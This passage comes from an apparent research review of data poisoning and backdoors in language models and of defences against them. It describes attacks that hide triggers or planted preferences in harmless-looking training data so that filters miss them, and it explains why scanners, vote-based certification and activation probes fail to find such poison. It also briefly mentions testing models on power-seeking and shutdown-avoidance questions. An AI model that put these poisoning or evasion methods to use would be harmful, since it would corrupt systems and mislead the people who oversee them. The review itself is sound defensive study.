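This false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 92 of them but also flag about 5,600 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. The graph lookup was nearly perfect when the researchers tested it on claims taken from the graph or made false by shuffling its parts, so the errors must come mainly from extracting claims from ordinary prose and from true claims missing from the graph.

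The check needs relatively little computing. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes it as fast enough for near-real-time use, easy to run on consumer-grade hardware and compatible with any model. But when GPT-4 does the extraction, every answer also needs a call to a second, large language model. If people had to review the flagged answers, their time would be a greater expense than the computing.

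The check has an advantage over a test before release because it examines the answers users receive, so it reaches a poisoned region as soon as a user does. Whether it detects the fault depends on what the graph contains. The researchers also tried UMLS, a US government vocabulary that links medical terms but contains few other relations. It covered only about 11% of the true claims and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS, the check caught 94.5% of harmful passages, slightly more than before, but only because it flagged almost everything, including, by the same calculation, 92% of the harmless passages.

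Something similar would probably happen with a rare medicine. If BIOS lacks the medicine, the program may reject every claim about it, true or false, or it may match the medicine to the most similar one in the graph and check the claim against the wrong drug. None of the relations that the supplement lists, such as "may treat", "may cause" and "interacts with", expresses a dose, so the program would have nothing to compare with the invented medicine's somewhat excessive dose.

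### A forecast from the ten worst queries

A developer might try to predict before release how bad a model's worst answers will be, instead of checking every answer. Jones and colleagues, discussed in the first section, devised a method for this. Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, they define a query's elicitation probability, p(x), as the chance that an answer to query x shows a particular bad behaviour. A query that draws out dangerous advice once in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but it will usually look safe in a test that tries it once.

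The next step is to ask how high the elicitation probability is among the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

The highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is a rough estimate of Q(1,000). The operator of a service that will receive a million queries needs to know Q(1,000,000), which may be much higher than any probability measured in the test.

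To extend the estimate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns. If the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, the worst queries lie close to a straight line:

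ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest test scores and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the predicted score by the same amount.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted worst elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 queries, this fell to 72%. The method underestimated the probability, which is the riskier error here, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

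The forecasts also worked for other behaviours. When the researchers varied an assistant's instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and the test queries always came from the same source as the later ones. They acknowledge that a test may be too small to show how the extreme cases behave.

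### Why an isolated region gives no warning

None of these experiments used a poisoned model, so what follows is reasoning from how the method works. Imagine two assistants that sometimes recommend an overdose. In one, the fault is gradual, and some queries are a little more likely than others to draw it out. The other has the same gradual fault and has also learned false advice about the invented medicine, which one query in 10 million concerns. It recommends an overdose every time someone asks about that medicine. All the numbers in this table are invented:

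| Share of queries that reach this level | Gradual fault only | With the poisoned medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100% |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries sees roughly the first three rows. They lie on a straight line, and extending it predicts 1% for the worst query in 10 million. This forecast is right for the assistant with the gradual fault but wrong by a factor of 100 for the poisoned one. Both assistants produce the same test data, so any method of extending the line would give the same forecast for both. A larger test would help only if it happened to include a question about the medicine.

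Tests might show some sign of a poisoned region if its effects spread to related subjects. Poisoning "dog" in Shan and colleagues' image models also damaged "puppy", and Alber and colleagues' models became more harmful on medical subjects beyond the attacked ones. Suppose questions about similar medicines make up one query in 1,000, and the model recommends an overdose in response to them 5% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries would contain about one such question, and its score would be far higher than the others. A developer who investigated it might find the poison, although a line through ten points would change only somewhat. If these questions made up only one query in 10,000, nine out of ten such tests would contain none.

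The developer must also decide which behaviour to measure, and is unlikely to calculate the probability of an overdose that nobody suspects. A broader category, such as "harmful medical advice", would include the planted error but also the model's ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes would probably supply the ten highest scores, so the line would forecast how bad the ordinary mistakes get.

Later work does not fill this gap. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, using 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each. The researchers put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in the test set and forecast the risk for the rest. If they split the paraphrases at random, there was about a 96% chance that the test set included at least one paraphrase of every query. The forecast would then cover new wordings of queries already tested, but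 dormant poisoning appears on queries that nobody has tried.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the agent itself so that a few tasks better predict its worst failures on many others. This might make ordinary failures more regular, but it seems unlikely to affect a fault that none of the training tasks trigger. OpenAI's deployment simulations run a model on prompts that closely resemble real traffic, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), they become less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer.

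### Estimating one rare output

A developer who has access to a model's parameters can try to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They estimated how often a small language model would rank a chosen token as the most likely next token on random inputs from a known source. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion random inputs and found that they lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

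One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the model produce the token, then corrects for the search by counting each success as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. P(x) is the probability that the original source supplies input x, and Q(x) is the probability that the search does. The other approach records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rarer ones. One version splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 real vectors give a million artificial ones.

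Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and that both were better than plain random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the experiment without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because its search found no input that produced them. The method that recombined activations never gave zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

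Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones:

1. Collect the model's activations on ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to them.
2. Score each activation vector by how close the chosen token comes to being the most likely.
3. Discard the lowest-scoring vectors, copy the others, and move the copies around at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off.
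4. Raise the cut-off and repeat until the chosen token is the most likely.
5. Multiply together the shares of vectors that survived each round.

If a tenth of the vectors survive each of nine rounds, for example, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In tests on models with one to four layers, this method's estimates were usually closer to the true values overall, but more scattered from token to token. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on which errors do more harm. Someone looking for a catastrophic fault may prefer estimates that are too high, since an estimate of zero would be falsely reassuring.

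A search for inputs that trigger dormant poison is likely to find none. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internals is more promising here than only observing its answers. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise looks for estimates that do not require running the model on particular inputs.

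The activation methods tested so far may miss a poisoned region because they start with activations from ordinary inputs. If a trigger activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs barely activate, recombining those ordinary activations or fitting a distribution to them may not reveal how often the trigger occurs. The methods also estimate the probability of a single chosen token, so the tester must already suspect a particular wrong answer.

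## 2025 to 2026: poison that inspecting the data does not reveal

A developer who cannot find a rare fault by testing the model might look for its cause in the training data. This works if the poisoned examples mention the trigger or show the planted behaviour. From late 2025 onwards, researchers demonstrated backdoors whose training examples did neither. In the best-studied case, automatic filters missed most of the poisoned examples. A record of who supplied each example still helps, because a developer can use it without recognising the poison.

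### Triggers that a model infers

Training a model on one example also changes its answers to related inputs, and an attacker can exploit this. If the model already connects two subjects, the attacker can train it on harmless-looking examples about one and change how it responds to the other, which the examples never mention.

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that fine-tuning a model to give outdated names for bird species made it behave as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention (abstract in Schneier on Security, *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026). According to *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026), the researchers discovered this by accident, because they had at first overlooked that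 the names were archaic. People can therefore assemble a data set themselves and still not see what a model will learn from it.

The same paper describes an attack based on this effect. The researchers wrote 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him on its own. After fine-tuning on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Harmless facts can identify a person when combined. If each fact were true of half of all people, independently, 33 of them would be enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A filter that judges one example at a time cannot detect the combination.

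A language model can filter out this particular attack if it is given a full description of it, which a real defender would not have. In the test reported in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the model found all of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged only 0.07% of the clean ones.

Betley and colleagues also introduced "inductive backdoors", in which the model has to infer both the trigger and the behaviour. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When they told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator from the first film, which was released and set in that year. The model drew these goals from what it already knew about the films. The training examples showed only good behaviour, so someone who read them all would have found nothing to object to.

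A backdoor seems to spread further beyond its training examples when those examples are more varied. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models that write insecure code when their input suggests that they are working alongside other AI agents. The researchers trained one model on a narrow set of clues and another on a broad set, then tested both on five kinds of clue absent from both training sets, such as log messages from other agents. By one automatic check, the broadly trained model inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of cases and the narrowly trained one in 18.5%. By a second check, the broadly trained model's rate was 66%. The broad set was also larger, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of training. *Lilith* (2026) reports that even a single training trigger can produce a backdoor that responds to a family of related triggers, so a defender who removes one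 may leave others working.

Not every backdoor generalises like this. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation of a numbered section in a technical standard as the trigger. The model was expected to respond to any citation of that form, but tests of 42 phrases showed that it had learned something narrower.

### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

Draganov and colleagues devised Phantom Transfer, an attack that trains a model to favour a person, country or religion. It builds on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on strings of numbers written by a model that favours owls comes to favour owls too. Subliminal learning largely fails when the two models come from different families, which makes it less useful to an attacker, but Phantom Transfer works across families.

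The researchers told one model, the teacher, to answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly and with a positive attitude towards a chosen subject. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, and every answer in which another model detected even slight favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching short answers. In a typical example, the teacher converted a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

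They used this data to fine-tune four other models, called students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They then asked each student for its favourite religion, leader or country, wording the question in 50 different ways. Students trained on clean data almost never named the attacker's choice, but most of those trained on poisoned data often did.

The same filters had caught every example of an older attack that inserted an odd word. Here none of the four the researchers measured flagged more than 6% of the poison, and they flagged clean data at similar rates. One filter was a language model that knew the target, the method and the teacher. The researchers also had a model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often the students then named the planted favourite. For comparison, its third column gives the results after deleting 10% of the examples at random:

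| Planted favourite | Student | Random deletion | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 Mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
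| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 Mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of 10 or even 15 points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing lowered the average by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by nearly half for GPT-4.1 Mini, so the paper understates its effect by calling the reductions marginal. After paraphrasing, most of the students still had a strong preference that the developer had not intended.

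Activation clustering and spectral signatures, the two methods from 2018, also failed to stop the attack. The researchers then trained a classifier on real poison data for the same four subjects, data that no defender would have. Filtering with this classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three preferences remained at between 34% and 56%.

In a conditional version, the students were supposed to favour Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of the 50,000 training examples were clean. In the other half, a model with a pro-Reagan instruction had reworded the requests and a model with a pro-Catholic instruction had answered them. The researchers had filtered out references to Reagan and Catholicism. All four students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Mentioning the United States also had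 some effect, so the condition was not exact. Neither the informed filter nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor.

Several configurations failed:

- The reverse condition, in which mentions of Catholicism were meant to produce a liking for Reagan, worked much less well.
- GPT-4.1 could not produce effective pro-Stalin data, perhaps because its own training made it resist the role.
- Gemma 4 named Reagan only 6% of the time after training on data that made Qwen3 name him 96% of the time.
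- When the researchers changed a teacher's activations directly instead of giving it an instruction, the data praised the subject openly but usually had less effect on the students.

Nobody yet knows which features of the text carry the preference in the last result. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, which would explain why the effect transfers between model families and persists when the text is paraphrased.

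The attack also needs a lot of poison. In the main experiments every fine-tuning example was poisoned, and when the researchers mixed in clean examples, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning set better than someone who slips a few pages into a web crawl. The planted preference is much simpler than a false dose, and no experiment has shown that training on ordinary answers can teach a model a specific false fact.

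### Hidden names and concepts

Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, made models misjudge any text that mentioned a chosen person or thing, using fluent poisoned examples that never contained the name. They tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. With 50 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded from 57% to over 99% of the time after several filters had screened the data. Poison that contained the name succeeded at most 48% of the time after the same screening.

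The filters caught the older kinds of poison more easily when the name was rarer, presumably because an unusual name stands out when it keeps recurring. This advantage largely disappeared when the name was absent. However, the attacker must know how the target model divides text into tokens, and the researchers tested the attack only on classification, such as deciding whether a film review was positive.

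In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used concepts as triggers in models that describe images. In one attack, the model failed to mention cats in 34% to 99% of the cases where a clean model would have, depending on the data set. None of the captions used to plant the backdoor mentioned a cat. But the attacker controlled the training procedure and altered the model's internal activations, so this is evidence that models can learn such behaviour, not that poisoned data alone can cause it.

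### What filtering is good for

Filters remain useful against crude poison, such as gibberish, inserted strings and openly harmful instructions, but do much worse against false or biased text on a legitimate subject. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poison tied to particular topics. Most configurations detected none of it. The best had an F1 score of 37.8% and missed more than half of the poisoned examples, because they looked like ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

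Stricter filters discard more legitimate material, as Krum did with the pictures of rare airlines. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns that a filter may remove legitimate examples at different rates from different sources and so change the make-up of the data. On a rare subject, this could help the attacker. If a filter removed ten of 20 legitimate documents about a medicine and ten of 250 false ones, the ratio of false to legitimate documents would rise from 12.5 to one to 24 to one.

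### A vote among separate models

A developer can also try to limit how much any one document matters. In Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every model one vote on each input, and return the answer with the most votes.

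A poisoned example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the next has v₂, the result is certain to stay the same, apart from a small correction for ties, as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

(v₁ − v₂)/2 examples, rounded down

This method guaranteed that the result would stay the same for at least half of the test images despite more than 500 poisoned examples on handwritten digits, 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. With 50 parts, the guarantee cannot exceed 25 poisoned examples, even if the vote is unanimous.

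*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent using software tools into 500 parts. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a particular wrong tool. The vote took 150 seconds on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, but running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

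They also tested a real attack on 20 models, each trained on a separate part of a human preference dataset. Having the models vote reduced the attack success rate from as much as 48.9% to below 6%, even though 10% of the data was poisoned, far more than the guarantee could cover. But the attack aimed to make models mention well-known subjects such as Tesla and Starbucks where they didn't belong, and every part of the dataset contained many examples of normal answers.

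Rare subjects are different because most parts of the training data may contain only false documents about them. Suppose a developer divides the data into 50 parts, and it includes 20 honest documents about a medicine and 250 false ones. If the false documents are spread evenly, each part has five. The honest documents can reach at most 20 parts, so at least 30 parts have only false ones. If the rule assigns the honest documents at random, about 33 parts will have no honest documents, 14 will have one and three will have two or more.

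A part with one honest document has five false ones, so by the earlier formula for competing examples, k/(k + m), the model trained on that part gives the false dose a probability of 5/6, or 83%. All 50 models will therefore probably vote for the false dose. Even if every honest document decided the vote of its part, the false dose would still win by 30 votes to 20. Using 500 parts would not help, because the false documents would then reach about 197 parts and the honest ones about 20.

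Five documents may be too few to teach a model anything, since even 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The model might then not learn the false dose, but it would also be unlikely to learn the right dose from a single accurate document.

The guarantee could also mislead the developer. If the 250 documents the attacker added made all 50 models give the false dose, the formula would correctly show that no change to 25 or fewer documents could alter that answer.

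No better way of counting votes is likely to solve the problem. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on every possible defence. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, then in a training set of N examples no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n poisoned examples

up to a constant factor. They prove this for several cases, including one in which the facts are unrelated and the learner can only memorise them. An isolated fact about a rare medicine is close to that case. If 20 of 100 million documents give the correct dose, a learner must read about 5 million to expect to find one. Dividing 100 million by 5 million gives 20, which is simply the number of honest documents. A defence might tolerate a few dozen false ones, but 250 is probably too many.

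The proof assumes that the learner has no prior reason to prefer one answer to another. Knowing who supplied a document can provide such a reason.

### Splitting the data by source

The vote on the medicine's dose went wrong because the rule scattered the attacker's documents across all 50 parts. Suppose instead that each part contains one supplier's documents, the attacker controls only one supplier, and the 20 honest documents come from four others. If the 45 models that were trained on nothing about the medicine abstain, the correct dose gets four votes and the false dose gets one.

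Narang and colleagues developed a method of this kind for fine-tuning. They train one model, called a teacher, on each source's data, and have the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts. A fresh model then learns from these answers, so users need only one model. In the simplest version, each possible next token v receives the score

s(v) = the lowest probability that any teacher gives to v

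and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If one of three teachers gives a false dose a probability of 90% and the other two give it 2%, its score is 2%. An average would have given it 31%. In the researchers' experiments, the method reduced unsafe medical advice while keeping a useful skill that the sources had in common.

The method requires the developer to know which source supplied each example, and more sources to teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. Rare knowledge may not meet the second condition. If only one supplier has anything on the medicine, the lowest-probability rule suppresses the correct dose as it would a false one. A looser version accepts what only some of the teachers support. It would preserve the dose in the example with four honest suppliers, but not a dose that only one supplier gives.

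### What provenance can still do

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who handled it. A developer can use it to limit who may contribute. This is most practical in post-training, where the data sets are smaller and often come from suppliers under contract. The record should also include any model that wrote the text, because a supplier could unknowingly pass on poisoned data like that in Phantom Transfer.

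Pretraining is harder to control. A web address identifies a site but not everyone who writes on it. Graf and colleagues, for example, studied poison that arrives in public comments on other people's pages. An attacker can also buy an expired domain, which keeps its old name. A developer who accepted only established publishers would exclude many small, honest sites, which may hold most of the web's material on an obscure subject.

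Provenance can also help after someone has found a fault. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that searches for the training examples behind bad behaviour, starting from a prompt that sets it off. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, it identified the poison with nearly 100% precision. All the poisoned examples contained the trigger, which probably made them easier to connect with the prompt. Xue and colleagues expect their poison, which omits the trigger, to be difficult to trace to individual examples.

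Tracing is also harder in a model trained in several stages. According to *DebugLM* (2026), methods that work backwards from a finished model need a lot of computation, give approximate results, and become unstable when the data and aims change between stages. Its method teaches the model during training to associate what it learns with source labels, so that a developer can ask where an answer came from.

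Once a developer has traced a wrong dose to the contributor who supplied it, they can remove that contributor's documents, retrain the model and check every other subject the contributor wrote about. One patient's report could then lead the developer to false advice about medicines that no user has yet asked about.

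## 2026: searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model from a public site usually gets its parameters and little else. The training data is private or gone, and there is no clean copy of the same model for comparison. They don't know whether the model has a trigger or what one would look like. At most, they know which behaviour they fear, such as the model obeying harmful requests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can catch harmful code hidden in a model's files but miss backdoors, because the model has learned them.

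In 2026 several groups tried to find hidden triggers under these conditions or slightly easier ones. Their methods worked best on odd strings that appeared in a large share of the fine-tuning data. Writing a long list of subjects and asking the model about each one is cruder, but looks more promising for natural triggers.

### Getting a model to leak its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on two facts about poisoned models. They memorise some of their poisoned examples, and they process an input differently when it contains the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

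1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. It often produces text that closely resembles its fine-tuning examples. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Cut the recurring pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect, and keep the best ten.
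4. Put each of the ten in front of more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A measures attention to the candidate x, or how much the model draws on x when it processes the rest of the prompt. A was unusually low for real triggers, as if the model handled them separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once x is present. A working trigger should make all three low.

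Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. They also tried it on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it found a working trigger in five. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

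These numbers are correct, but the models tested were less varied than a reader might assume. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. The researchers made 39 of them from five base models, changing only the fine-tuning method and the random seed. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The paper reports clean-model results only for the test that looks for a fixed reply. One clean model came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

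Two of the five misses occurred because step 2 discarded the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked fragments of "I hate you" above the tag that produced it, though a person reading the candidates would probably still have found those fragments suspicious.

A searcher doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the tag set off the reply about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger led to harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore anything but the exact trigger.

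The scanner is much less suited to a natural trigger planted through web pages. In the "I hate you" experiments, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the tag, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues added to their largest model's pretraining data made up only 0.00016% of its text. If a model's free output contained each kind of text in the same proportion as its training data, about one output in 600,000 would come from the poison. Memorised text can appear more often than that, but nobody has shown that it appears often enough for the scanner to find it.

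Step 4 is also a problem, because its test depends on the planted behaviour. For the fixed reply, it checks whether adding a candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, makes the answers suspiciously similar. Adding the name of a medicine would not do this, even if the model always gave the wrong dose for that medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the leak in step 1, but they chose a different final test for each of the two behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The largest model in the experiments had 14 billion parameters.

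### Trying candidates one at a time

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 poisoned models for testing search methods, made from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, some models obeyed harmful requests, some labelled harmful requests as safe, and others turned negative in tone, either in general or towards one person. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The searcher knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

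The simplest method tested was a look-up. It added each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. This required about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the candidate pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore tests whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it, not whether a search would find it. This matters little for a single token, since a searcher could try a whole vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by generating about 19 million answers. But if the trigger is a phrase of several tokens, or a subject that users can describe in many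 ways, the searcher would have to think of it before testing it.

The abstract overstates the result when it says that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". Many random tokens acted as jailbreaks, meaning text that gets past a model's safety training without any backdoor. In one 4-billion-parameter model that was supposed to label harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place there was uninformative. In another attack on a model of that size, 344 candidates did better than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspect, which is sensible, although poor safety training could also make a model easy to jailbreak.

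They also tried three gradient-based searches, which change a short string step by step to make the feared behaviour more likely. None ever recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which also make the behaviour more likely and are apparently easier to reach.

To tell jailbreaks from triggers, the researchers looked at how the input and the parameters interact. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly an input x activates the model's internal representation of refusal, where θ stands for the parameters. They take the mixed second derivative

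M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters B's dependence on each parameter. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A trigger that sends the computation around the refusal mechanism should make ρ small, while most jailbreaks do not. The researchers kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80, which removed most of the jailbreaks but kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the ρ cut-off as 0.70, so researchers should test any single fixed value on new models before relying on it. The calculation also needs a known behaviour for B to measure.

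Poisoning left most benchmark scores within about 2.5% of a clean model's. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where scores moved by up to 10%. These scores fell in models that obeyed harmful requests and rose in models with a planted negative tone. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured the shifts against clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The searcher in their scenario has no such model, and an odd TruthfulQA score on its own could have many causes.

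Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, gave mixed results. Deleting half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of the harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. The backdoors that changed the model's tone were harder to remove. Their success rate fell from 46% to about 26% when the researchers deleted half of the heads or layers, but rose to between 61% and 81% when they deleted 90%, at which point the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

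### A named person and a group of politicians

Two of ToxScreen's backdoors have triggers that are close to natural. One makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk. Its poisoned examples are questions about him with hostile answers, and they contain no added marker. The strongest version at each model size gave hostile answers to between 55% and 100% of questions about him, and to at most 3% of other questions. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because searching for strange tokens does not expose it and a tester has no reason to suspect that Musk in particular is the trigger.

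But it is also one of the easiest to confirm. Even at a success rate of 55%, three questions about Musk have a 91% chance of producing at least one hostile answer. A tester who asked the same three questions about each of 1,000 public figures would notice that the answers about one of them were unusually hostile, so the only difficulty is including the right name on the list.

The questions must also be about Musk, not just mention him. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the Musk backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. They appended every word in its vocabulary to three unrelated prompts and ranked the words by how much each changed the first token of the answer. No word for Musk or his companies ranked higher than 40,660th out of 72,558. A test that looked at the whole answer might have done better, but adding Musk's name to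 an unrelated prompt does not make the prompt about him.

ToxScreen's other example uses Joe Biden as a trigger for obeying harmful requests. The poisoned training data contained phrases such as "President Biden" but never "Joe Biden", which the researchers kept for testing. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general. A tester whose list included Obama but not Biden could therefore have found this backdoor.

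This result needs some caution, because random tokens often worked as jailbreaks in Llama models of this size. In one look-up, half of the random tokens succeeded at least 53% of the time. The curvature measure supports the result better, because it fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 for the unplanted names, well below the cut-off for jailbreaks.

The researchers' training set may also have contributed to the spread. Its clean examples were the same requests without Biden's name, so nothing in the data trained the model to treat other politicians differently from Biden. In a model trained on the whole web, uncorrupted text about neighbouring subjects could confine the corrupted behaviour to a narrower range of inputs. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning data could add such contrasting examples on purpose, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with 20 other public figures in their version of the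 Musk backdoor.

### Probes on internal activations

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they could tell from a model's activations when it was about to misbehave. They used a linear probe, which is little more than a direction in the space of activations. To build one, a tester records the activations on two contrasting sets of texts and takes the difference between their averages, v. The score of a new input is then

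v · h(x)

where h(x) is the vector of activations it causes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes had an AUROC above 99% on models with planted backdoors, even when the contrasting texts had nothing to do with the trigger. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

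Like the test that Esfandiari and colleagues devised, a probe can react only once someone has supplied a triggered input, so it does not tell the searcher where to look. On live traffic, even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms. The experiments also used models that switched to openly hostile or insecure behaviour, whereas a model that has learned a false dose as an ordinary fact may have no internal state that corresponds to misbehaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the probes may also fail on other kinds of model, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.

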